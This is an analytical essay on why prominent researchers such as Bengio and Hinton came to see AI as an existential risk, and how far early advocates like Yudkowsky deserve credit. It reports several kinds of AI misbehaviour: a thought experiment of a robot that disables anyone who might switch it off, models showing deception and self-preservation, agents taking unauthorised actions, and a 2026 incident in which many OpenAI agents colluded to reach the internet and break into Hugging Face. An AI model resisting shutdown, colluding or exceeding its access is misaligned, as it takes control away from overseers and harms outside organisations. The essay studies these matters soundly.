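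The book made Bengio more aware of the risk but did not change his belief that AI research was on a good path. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he thought at the time that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He reasoned that the benefits would arrive long before the danger, and that nobody could design safety mechanisms for systems that didn't exist yet. He was glad that some people were studying the problem, and he continued his own work.

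Yoshua Bengio describes changing his mind gradually after trying ChatGPT, though Time called his reaction "visceral". He first looked for the program's failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed by its command of language, and when GPT-4 appeared he saw clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it, so he had a specific reason to think the remaining gap was small. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Hinton persuaded him that superhuman AI would follow automatically, because digital computers can exchange information vastly faster than people, who exchange only about 39 bits a second when they talk.

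Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He believes that researchers, himself included until 2023, avoid this conclusion because it threatens their sense that their work is good. That is plausible, but as he acknowledges, psychology can explain beliefs on either side. In another essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him not to worry.

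Bengio went on to chair the International AI Safety Report, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. According to The Decoder, he planned to step down as scientific director of the research institute Mila. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) put LawZero's funding at nearly $30 million and its staff at 15 researchers. LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", which would estimate what is true and explain its reasoning without pursuing goals of its own. Karnofsky wanted a similar tool in 2012, but he had come to doubt that it was practical years before Bengio adopted the idea.

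### People who knew the argument and rejected it

In June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark held a public debate in Toronto with Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, on whether AI research posed an existential threat. Most of the audience thought it did both before and after the debate, but opinion moved slightly toward LeCun and Mitchell. Their rejection of the argument cannot be explained by unfamiliarity with it.

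LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, but he denies that existing methods will get them there soon or that people will fail to give such machines suitable goals. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human wish to dominate came from evolution, so machines would not have it unless someone built it in.

Russell answered him that year in a Facebook discussion that Bengio also joined. He gave a version of Omohundro's chess argument in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables anyone who might switch it off. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine such an objective without safeguards. He expected people to find mistakes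 and correct them, much as they write laws to restrain companies.

The dispute is therefore about whether designers can correct their mistakes in time. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, used the same comparison with law in 2024 and drew the opposite conclusion. Legislators can close the loopholes that companies find, but people may not get many chances to correct a machine that is more intelligent than the best legal team. LeCun's reply to the coffee robot is a good reason to doubt that anyone would build that particular robot, but it doesn't show that designers will think of every safeguard a more complicated machine needs.

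Mitchell rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that nothing known about human minds suggests pure rationality can exist apart from emotions and culture, which shape how people think and what they want. In her view, a machine that understood people well enough to outwit them would also understand that they didn't want to be turned into paperclips. She also thought human-level AI was much further off than AI developers believed.

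Mitchell's evidence comes from people, and machines may work differently. A machine might also understand what people want without wanting the same thing, as a fraudster does. But the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that high intelligence can be combined with bad goals. It doesn't cover how often training would produce that combination, so she could be wrong about the thesis and still be right that the danger is small.

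Richard Sutton expects powerful AI and doubts that people will stay in charge. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He thought people should prepare for this and welcome it. He accepts more of the argument than LeCun or Mitchell does, and rejects only the judgement that this outcome would be a disaster. Better evidence about AI could change LeCun's or Mitchell's mind, but Sutton's disagreement is about what is worth preserving. Bengio warned that a few people with a related attitude, who value intelligence over humanity, might deliberately give a machine the goal of preserving itself.

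### Faster progress

The simplest explanation for the changes of mind is that AI improved faster than researchers expected. This fits Hinton and Bengio well. Both had already accepted that superhuman machines could be hard to control, and in 2023 both stopped believing that such machines were far off. Their cases are not independent, though, because Bengio cites Hinton's reasoning as part of his own.

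This explanation fits Karnofsky less well. He had decided by early 2015 that the risk was real. During that year he came to think that AI might transform society sooner than he had expected, and this persuaded him to make the risk a priority. Russell changed his mind before most of the surprising progress had happened.

Shorter timelines also don't make everyone more worried. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected HLMI much sooner than those in its 2022 survey, but they gave a lower mean probability of an extremely bad outcome. Rapid progress seems to make the danger urgent for people who already think control will be difficult. Someone who expects engineers to solve that problem along the way, as LeCun does, can see the same progress without being alarmed.

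### Clearer arguments and a larger audience

Researchers might also have changed their minds because the argument improved or because more of them heard it. Karnofsky's account supports the second explanation. He thought *Superintelligence* made nearly the same case as MIRI had, but friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. Several years later, Gates's interviews and Field's survey still found many researchers who barely knew the argument.

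Bengio's case shows that an argument can have little effect by itself. He read Russell's book in 2019 and understood it, but continued his work as before. The book may still have mattered, because in 2023 he already knew why rapid progress could be dangerous, while someone unfamiliar with the argument might have seen GPT-4 only as a better product.

Experiments on persuasion add little, because their participants were not a random sample of AI researchers. Scott Alexander ran one online, which he announced in the Slate Star Codex post *AI Persuasion Experiment*. He asked readers to try an essay about AI risk and answer questions, and assigned them to one of two versions of the test by the first letter of their surname. Anyone could take part, and participants could stop reading at any point. Such a test can compare how essays affect readers of one blog, but it cannot show how AI researchers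 in general would respond to them.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 people's anonymous responses from before and after the event could be matched. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

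| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |
| Everyone, including one person with none | 89 | 33% | 7% |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the effect. Participants chose from seven ranges, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was also unusual, since its starting median was ten times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The "experts" had rated their own knowledge of the argument, and the 20% figure for them represents two people. The event does show that an hour of discussion can change the views of interested newcomers, at least immediately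 afterward, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

### Behaviour that the argument predicted

Early advocates expected capable systems to deceive people and resist correction. Observing systems do so would be better evidence than any thought experiment. LawZero (2025) said that Bengio founded the organization in response to signs of deception, self-preservation and misaligned goals in the most advanced models. But he had changed his mind two years earlier, and Hinton, Karnofsky and Russell had also changed theirs by then, so this evidence cannot explain why any of the four first became concerned. It may have strengthened their concern or changed what they did about it.

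In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, some of them against outside organisations. Such incidents need not settle the dispute between LeCun and Russell, because a sceptic can accept that the agents misbehaved and still treat it as an engineering fault that companies will fix. The disclosures could matter more to undecided researchers, but AI Impacts' latest survey came too early to measure any effect.

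### Money, jobs and recruitment

Opinion in a field can also change because different people join it. After Karnofsky changed his mind, Open Philanthropy made a series of grants to bring more people into AI safety research:

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| July 2017 | Bengio's institute in Montreal | $2,400,000 |
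| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 |
| January 2021 | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $11,955,246 |

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the first grant to MIRI came "despite strong reservations" about its research. Open Philanthropy said it had also found the quality of that research difficult to judge. It also supported companies. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* discusses whether Karnofsky regretted a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

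The Montreal grant is a useful test of whether funding changed researchers' opinions. Of the $2.4 million, $1.6 million was for Bengio and his co-investigators. This came to $400,000 a year for four years, the most Bengio had said he could use for safety research. Two years into the grant, he still regarded existential danger as distant. The grant did not change his mind, though it may have kept him and his students in touch with people who were more worried.

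Open Philanthropy also had a longer-term plan. It explained in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017) that many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving elsewhere, so supporting safety research there could influence people throughout the field. Dewey, who had surveyed the field for Open Philanthropy, argued that growth at least gave funders something to measure. However, growth measures recruitment, and a well-funded field can attract researchers even if its central claim is false.

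In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how this recruitment works. They argue that career advice, online forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another and sustain a community that shares moral convictions as well as claims about AI. A student might meet the argument on a forum, get career advice, win an essay prize and then take a job where most colleagues agree with it. Members of this community have also moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives their ideas influence outside it.

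Open Philanthropy's records contain examples of such overlap. Nick Beckstead, who had defended giving to reduce extinction risk in the comments on Karnofsky's 2010 post, investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, later investigated a grant to Bengio's institute. Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute all helped fund LawZero. Support from several of these organisations is therefore less independent than it might seem from a list of their names. Shared funding does not make anyone's argument wrong, and people who believe in a danger would naturally fund one another's work on it.

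Companies also pay researchers to make AI more capable, which gives those researchers a financial reason to discount the risks. Bengio's point about protecting one's self-image applies to anyone whose career depends on that work. Recruitment explains the growth of AI safety research well, but it explains the answers to AI Impacts' surveys less well, because Grace's checks on the 2023 round showed that people deeply worried about AI risk did not account for the median answer.

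### Conversion and turnover

Surveys of different people at different times can't show whether individuals changed their minds. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and half of the researchers then leave, with 200 worried researchers among the 500 who stay. If 300 of the 500 newcomers who replace them are worried, the number of worried researchers rises from 400 to 500 without anyone changing their mind. Such surveys can also miss people who became worried if enough unworried newcomers offset them.

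Surveying the same people more than once would help show whether individuals changed their minds or the mix of respondents changed. The group that surveyed AI researchers in 2019 did this on a small scale by resurveying people who had answered AI Impacts' first survey. Their combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Researchers could ask a larger panel about each step of the argument for AI risk as well as the final probability.

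The four explanations predict different results in such a panel. If faster progress is responsible, people's timelines should shorten before their concern rises, mostly among those who already doubted that control would be easy. Researchers could test the effect of arguments most clearly by having a randomly chosen half of the panel read or discuss them, then questioning everyone again months later. If dangerous behaviour matters, people should become less confident after the 2026 disclosures that systems can be switched off, even if their timelines stay the same. If recruitment explains most of the change, long-standing members' answers should hardly change, while newcomers' answers should differ from theirs.

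The 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute offer another way to test the effect of funding. If the winners later became much more concerned than applicants who narrowly missed out, funding probably changed what the winners believed or whom they talked to. Gates's interviewees would be a good first group to study for the effect of progress, because they gave their views on control and shutdown before ChatGPT appeared.

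## What later endorsement says about the early advocates

When experts accept a view that was once unpopular, the people who held it first tend to get credit for everything they said at the time. Early advocates claimed that AI risk deserved research, and they made at least four other claims, about when powerful systems would come, how people would build them, what would go wrong, and which work would help. A researcher who signs a statement about extinction supports the claim that the risk deserved research and perhaps some of the claims about what would go wrong, but the signature is not evidence that the Singularity Institute (SI) knew how to make a machine safe.

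### Five claims and what became of them

The early advocates' claim that AI risk deserved research has held up best. Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article of September 2026, reports Forecasting Research Institute estimates that don't assume any particular pace of AI progress. The median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.4%. These are opinions and could be wrong, but a danger this large deserves some research even at a modest probability, and many forecasters with no stake in SI's reputation now assign it one.

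Yudkowsky's early predictions about timing were badly wrong. Garfinkel (2022) reports in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that, until at least 1999, Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology would probably transform the world by 2010 and kill everyone by default. He thought the only defence was to build a superintelligence first, which was a large part of the reason for founding SI. In 2001 SI guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010, but stressed that this was a guess and depended on funding. It was also designing a programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

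Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, came much closer. At the end of 2011 he wrote that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025. His average date was 2028, because he allowed for long delays. In an interview quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he expected an AI boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, with human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened".

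The boom came about when Legg predicted. His forecast of human-level AI is harder to judge, partly because he made the disagreement part of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model might mark the start of the age of AGI. Legg had been more cautious. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI agent would handle the mental tasks most people typically do. He expected AI with the full range of human thought three to six years after that. If he meant the same thing by human-level AI in both forecasts, his date of 2025 was probably a few years early. That miss is still small compared with the 19-year shift in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, whose combined date for a more demanding standard moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 by 2024.

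| Made | By | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Transformative nanotechnology by 2010 | Wrong |
| 2001 | SI | SI's own AI surpasses people by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | A small team with little computing power sets off an intelligence explosion | Wrong so far about computing power; the explosion is an open question |
| 2011 | Legg | One system learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language by about 2019 | Late |
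| 2011 | Legg | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 | Close, but disputed |

Yudkowsky's picture of how people would build AI has also aged poorly. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. In his typical scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement," a small team finds a deep insight and writes a program clever enough to rewrite itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky said that growth by a factor of 10^20 within a week was conceivable, but only at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology.

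Yudkowsky argued that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, that the brain doesn't look much more complicated than an operating system, and that a small change in design separates people from chimpanzees. As Garfinkel points out in reply to the first argument, a program for a human-level mind could be short and still need an enormous amount of computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated content, and the leading AI companies have since spent heavily on both. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense that now looks like a dead end. A sudden jump may still come if AI takes over AI research, as the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" feared in 2026, but it would start in some of the world's largest computing facilities.

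Early advocates were more accurate about what would go wrong. They expected capable systems to deceive people and gain access they had not been given. Models have since shown a tendency to scheme, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to reach the open internet and broke into Hugging Face without the researchers running the test knowing. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour from a chess robot. But it was not a takeover, and it doesn't confirm the whole argument. Classic versions of the argument usually assumed a very sudden take-off, which many people in the field no longer find convincing, though there is no consensus against it.

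Of the early advocates' claims, those about which work would help have held up worst. SI wanted to develop what it called "Friendliness theory", mathematics that would let a machine keep safe goals while it rewrote itself. Companies instead train their models on vast amounts of data and adjust them with human feedback, which does not require SI's theory. In December 2020 MIRI, as SI was by then called, told supporters that a research programme it had begun in 2017 and kept mostly private had largely failed, in that neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. By 2024 MIRI had put public communication and policy ahead of technical research.

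### Karnofsky's objections, rechecked

Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that SI lacked impressive endorsements no longer applies to AI risk as a cause. It still partly applies to SI, because he wanted people to endorse SI's own arguments and the importance of its theory, and few later endorsers did. The closest to such an endorsement may be Paul Christiano's June 2022 post listing where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky.

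Karnofsky's argument about tools became outdated. He was right that powerful tools would come first, since early chatbots answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But companies then turned the same models into agents by putting them inside a program that carries out the actions they propose and feeds back the results. Tallinn had described almost exactly this "master" program to him in 2011 and called it trivial. Muehlhauser was also right that people would want agents because they are more useful.

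Karnofsky's prediction about SI's theory holds up much better. He expected people who worked with those tools to redo and surpass SI's work, and most safety research now consists of experiments on trained models. His complaint about feedback also holds up. MIRI's private programme ran for about three years before its leaders gave up on it, and outsiders had little chance to point out its problems sooner.

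Nobody has tested the critic's claim that a superhuman AI with a carefully checked proof of safety would still have a 90% chance of ending in disaster, because nobody has built such an AI. Yudkowsky disputed the figure in 2012, but ten years later he thought disaster was almost certain, which made him more pessimistic about the plan than his critic had been.

Karnofsky had advised committed donors to save their money until a better organisation appeared, and a reader had asked how likely that was within five or ten years. One appeared after four, when Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre at Berkeley in August 2016. Donors who followed the advice would have had a good organisation to give to, but if everyone had followed it in 2012, SI might have closed and there might have been fewer people to recruit.

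### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

In a post in the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was virtually certain to die from misaligned AI and could at best hope to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel thought the post frightened many people because Yudkowsky had written it, even though it contained hardly any new argument. He replied that people forming a view of the risk should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel took the danger seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits.

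Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's record: his forecasts about nanotechnology and SI's own AI, his debate with Hanson, and two arguments that Garfinkel thought he had overstated. One was the general case for AI risk as it stood in the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky, by his own recollection, put the chance of doom at around 50%. The other was the theorem about circular preferences that Omohundro had also used, which critics such as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, think is of little use for predicting how real systems will behave. Garfinkel added that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with his failed forecasts. Garfinkel also called his own examples cherry-picked and gave even odds that he would end up correcting something.

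Some readers replied that the oldest examples were unfair. Yudkowsky was about 20 in 1999, and his website tells visitors to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One commenter compared the exercise to digging up somebody's bad high-school essay. Garfinkel rejected the comparison because most teenagers with a bad opinion about nuclear power do not found an organisation on it and spend years working there. The old belief also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one, since in both cases he thought a new technology would probably kill everyone soon. But Garfinkel slightly overstated Yudkowsky's failure to reckon with his early predictions. In a later essay, Yudkowsky mocked his own forecasts from 1999 and pointed out that hardly anybody he knew was attaching probabilities to predictions then.

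Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a better objection. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with clean records mostly have them because they never made a bold claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that we should defer to people mainly to find out which ideas deserve attention, and that few people had done better by that standard. Effective altruists had moved much closer to Yudkowsky's views over ten years, which Ngo thought was stronger evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

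Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. The community already took AI risk seriously, so it needed to know whether the danger was 5% or 99%. Shah showed why a funder might care about the difference. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered plague can save humanity only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone. If the figure is under 50%, the same work loses less than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% second-hand, and other commenters guessed that Yudkowsky's considered figure was nearer 95%, which would still reduce the value of work on plagues by 95%.

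Ngo thought that a sensible donor would never copy Yudkowsky's number in this way. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the main claims behind his research and Ngo is 10% confident. A donor who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, then weights the result at 30% and Ngo's figure at 70%, ends up at about 20%. That only doubles the value of funding the research, and Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the donor's other uncertainties. Shah objected that moving from 10% to 20% of a budget is a large change for whoever is spending it.

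Garfinkel later conceded that his post did too little to support its central claim, because it never weighed the failed forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience. He said he might drop the example about the theorem. He stood by the rest, and added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers get attached to their theories, and they may be early because they are more confident than the evidence justifies. He said that former sceptics, such as Karnofsky, have at least shown that they can change their minds.

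Ngo and Garfinkel are both largely right, because they are judging different things. Yudkowsky has a strong claim to credit for choosing the subject, but his estimates of the risk deserve much less deference, and the later endorsements don't support them. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk at 10%, far below "virtually certain". A person could accept every signed statement since 2023 and still think Yudkowsky far too pessimistic.

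### How much agreement is worth

Expert endorsement should also change an outsider's estimate of how likely the concern is to be sound. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows by how much. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider in 2005 gives a 10% chance that the concern about AI is sound. Out of 1,000 worlds that look the same to her, the concern is sound in 100 and unsound in 900. She then notices that most AI researchers are silent about it. She expects this silence in 80% of the worlds where the concern is sound, since few researchers have heard the argument and speculation is bad for their careers, and in 97% of the worlds where it is unsound. That leaves 80 sound worlds and 873 unsound ones, so her estimate falls to about 8%.

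Twenty years later, many researchers have endorsed the concern. If she thinks this had a 70% chance of happening in a sound world and a 35% chance in an unsound one, 56 sound worlds and about 306 unsound ones remain, and her belief rises to about 15%. But the endorsers may mostly have followed one another, which can happen whether or not the concern is sound, so she might raise the 35% to 55%. Then about 480 unsound worlds remain, and her belief is only about 10%, where she started.

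| Evidence | Probability if sound | Probability if unsound | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | — | — | 10% |
| Early silence | 0.8 | 0.97 | 8% |
| Later endorsement, mostly independent | 0.7 | 0.35 | 15% |
| Later endorsement, mostly copied | 0.7 | 0.55 | 10% |

The last two rows are alternatives, and each follows from the row for early silence. The starting probability matters more than either row. Someone who began at 50% would finish at about 62% or 51% on the same evidence, depending on which row applies.

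The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the principle behind the last row. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who can't judge the subject directly should choose between experts who disagree. Counting the experts on each side can mislead, as Goldman showed with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four got it from the same source.

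Even followers who sometimes disagree can add no evidence. Suppose Ann endorses a claim, and Bob agrees with her 80% of the time, whether or not she is right. His agreement is equally likely in both cases, so the probabilities cancel in Bayes's rule and the novice should ignore him. Goldman calls someone like Bob a "non-discriminating reflector". Bob adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Ann when she is right than when she is wrong.

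Goldman describes two ways Bob's agreement with Ann can give a novice more evidence for a claim. Bob might reach the claim without Ann, for example through his own experiment. Or he might hear her reasons, look for objections she never considered, and agree only after he has answered them. The novice can therefore still learn from the agreement of people who influenced each other, provided they checked the claim themselves.

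In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A simple case also poses a problem for the principle. If Bob is good at choosing whom to follow, his choice of Ann is some evidence that she is reliable, even if he never checks anything else she says.

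By Goldman's test, the best-known endorsers of AI risk fall somewhere between gurus' followers and independent witnesses. Russell raised the question in 1995, before SI existed, although he later cited Omohundro and Bostrom. Bengio got part of his argument from Hinton but also tested chatbots himself, which is Goldman's second route. A signer who simply trusted Hinton and Bengio adds very little evidence, and outsiders can't tell how many signers did this.

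Goldman's principle also weakens the use of other researchers' silence as evidence against the early advocates. If Krueger was right that the main reasons for not worrying were cultural, and thousands of researchers were silent because everyone else was, their silence was only slightly stronger evidence than the silence of a few. Karnofsky gave it far more weight than that in 2012.

### The causes nobody remembers

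Because AI risk became famous, people ask whether the early advocates of AI risk research were far-sighted. They rarely ask this about advocates whose cause never won over the experts. Suppose 200 small groups each pick a neglected danger more or less at random, and experts later take up ten of those dangers. All ten groups will look far-sighted, even though some were just lucky.

Yudkowsky's own career includes one of the forgotten causes, the risk from nanotechnology. In 1999 he was as worried about it as he later became about AI, and he reasoned in much the same way, starting from a technology that seemed close and concluding that disaster seemed inevitable. If experts had taken up nanotechnology risk and ignored AI risk, people might now praise him for his warnings about nanotechnology and treat his worry about AI as a youthful mistake. One of his causes won wide support and the other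 failed, and considering both is more informative than considering either alone.

This selection has little effect on the estimate of AI risk itself, because Hinton's reasons for fearing AI would be just as good or bad if nobody had ever worried about nanotechnology. It matters much more when assessing the early advocates' judgement, because one success from an unknown number of attempts is weak evidence of skill. Legg's forecast is weak evidence for the same reason, since many people have published dates for human-level AI and some were bound to pick the mid-2020s.

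A fair test would start with a list of warnings that someone compiled without knowing how they turned out. It might include every organised warning between 1990 and 2010 that a new technology could kill a large part of humanity and that the relevant experts were wrong to ignore it. AI and nanotechnology would be on the list, and probably engineered viruses and particle colliders too. Researchers could then count separately how many warnings later gained expert support and how many proved correct. SI's success in gaining expert support would be unremarkable if one warning in three did so, but would suggest good judgement if only one in fifty did.

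Judging an individual's forecasts also requires a comparison group, and the lack of one is the most serious gap in Garfinkel's case. He listed Yudkowsky's worst forecasts but nobody else's. A better study would use the same rules to score everyone who published AI forecasts between, say, 2000 and 2010. It would also need a way to treat the many AI researchers who published none, since they have no misses on record but also failed to predict the progress of the next fifteen years.

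### Where the early advocates stand now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later Insider.gr called both men AI researchers and described the book as the most extreme version of a warning that experts inside and outside the industry had given for years. Ten years earlier *Popular Science* had reserved the label "AI researcher" for people who built working systems, and used it to exclude people like Yudkowsky and Soares.

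According to the article, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before that autumn, as attention shifted to how AI would affect the economy. Then OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and other companies reported similar incidents. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development. In the article's account, the doomers were now prominent again.

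The journalists did not adopt the book's conclusion. They wrote that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all and that it probably won't, though the odds are worryingly high. They took their numbers from the Forecasting Research Institute and gave none from Yudkowsky. One participant in the institute's study thought a disaster on that scale would most plausibly come from human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. So the press now takes the early advocates' subject seriously but gets its probability estimates from others, roughly as Garfinkel had recommended.

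People who know the field are sharply divided about Yudkowsky. Garfinkel had encountered the view that Yudkowsky is almost the only person who can think clearly about alignment, but also knew people who dismissed him just because he has no formal credentials. Shah had heard several machine learning researchers refer to "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky", and wondered how many had dismissed AI risk altogether because they encountered his version of it first. If many had, some of the early silence was a reaction to Yudkowsky rather than to the argument itself.

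Other critics object more to the movement around the early advocates than to any one person. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, for example, described how its forums, jobs and prizes reinforce one another. Goldman's principle supports part of this complaint. When many of the people who agree share a funder, an outsider should count them as fewer independent sources. That doesn't make them wrong, and funding did not always produce agreement, as Bengio's case showed.

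Garfinkel, a member of the movement, worried that exaggerated fear could make it look irrational or cultish, cause its members needless anxiety, and possibly lead someone to do something drastic and harmful. He posted his criticism on the movement's forum. One reader was surprised that the rules allowed it, and another replied that forbidding such posts would be far worse. A guru's followers would not have had this argument, though one example can't show how independent effective altruists are in general.

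How much the early advocates achieved is a separate question from how accurate they were. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had massively increased the number of people who take AI risk seriously, and that this had probably done a lot of good. To show why this influence shouldn't affect how far people trust Yudkowsky's forecasts, Garfinkel imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had given his readers the same ideas. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his predictions would be just as reliable. His influence is itself uncertain. Shah thought it plausible that Bostrom would have written *Superintelligence*, and that Russell would have given his talks about control, even if Yudkowsky had never taken up the subject.
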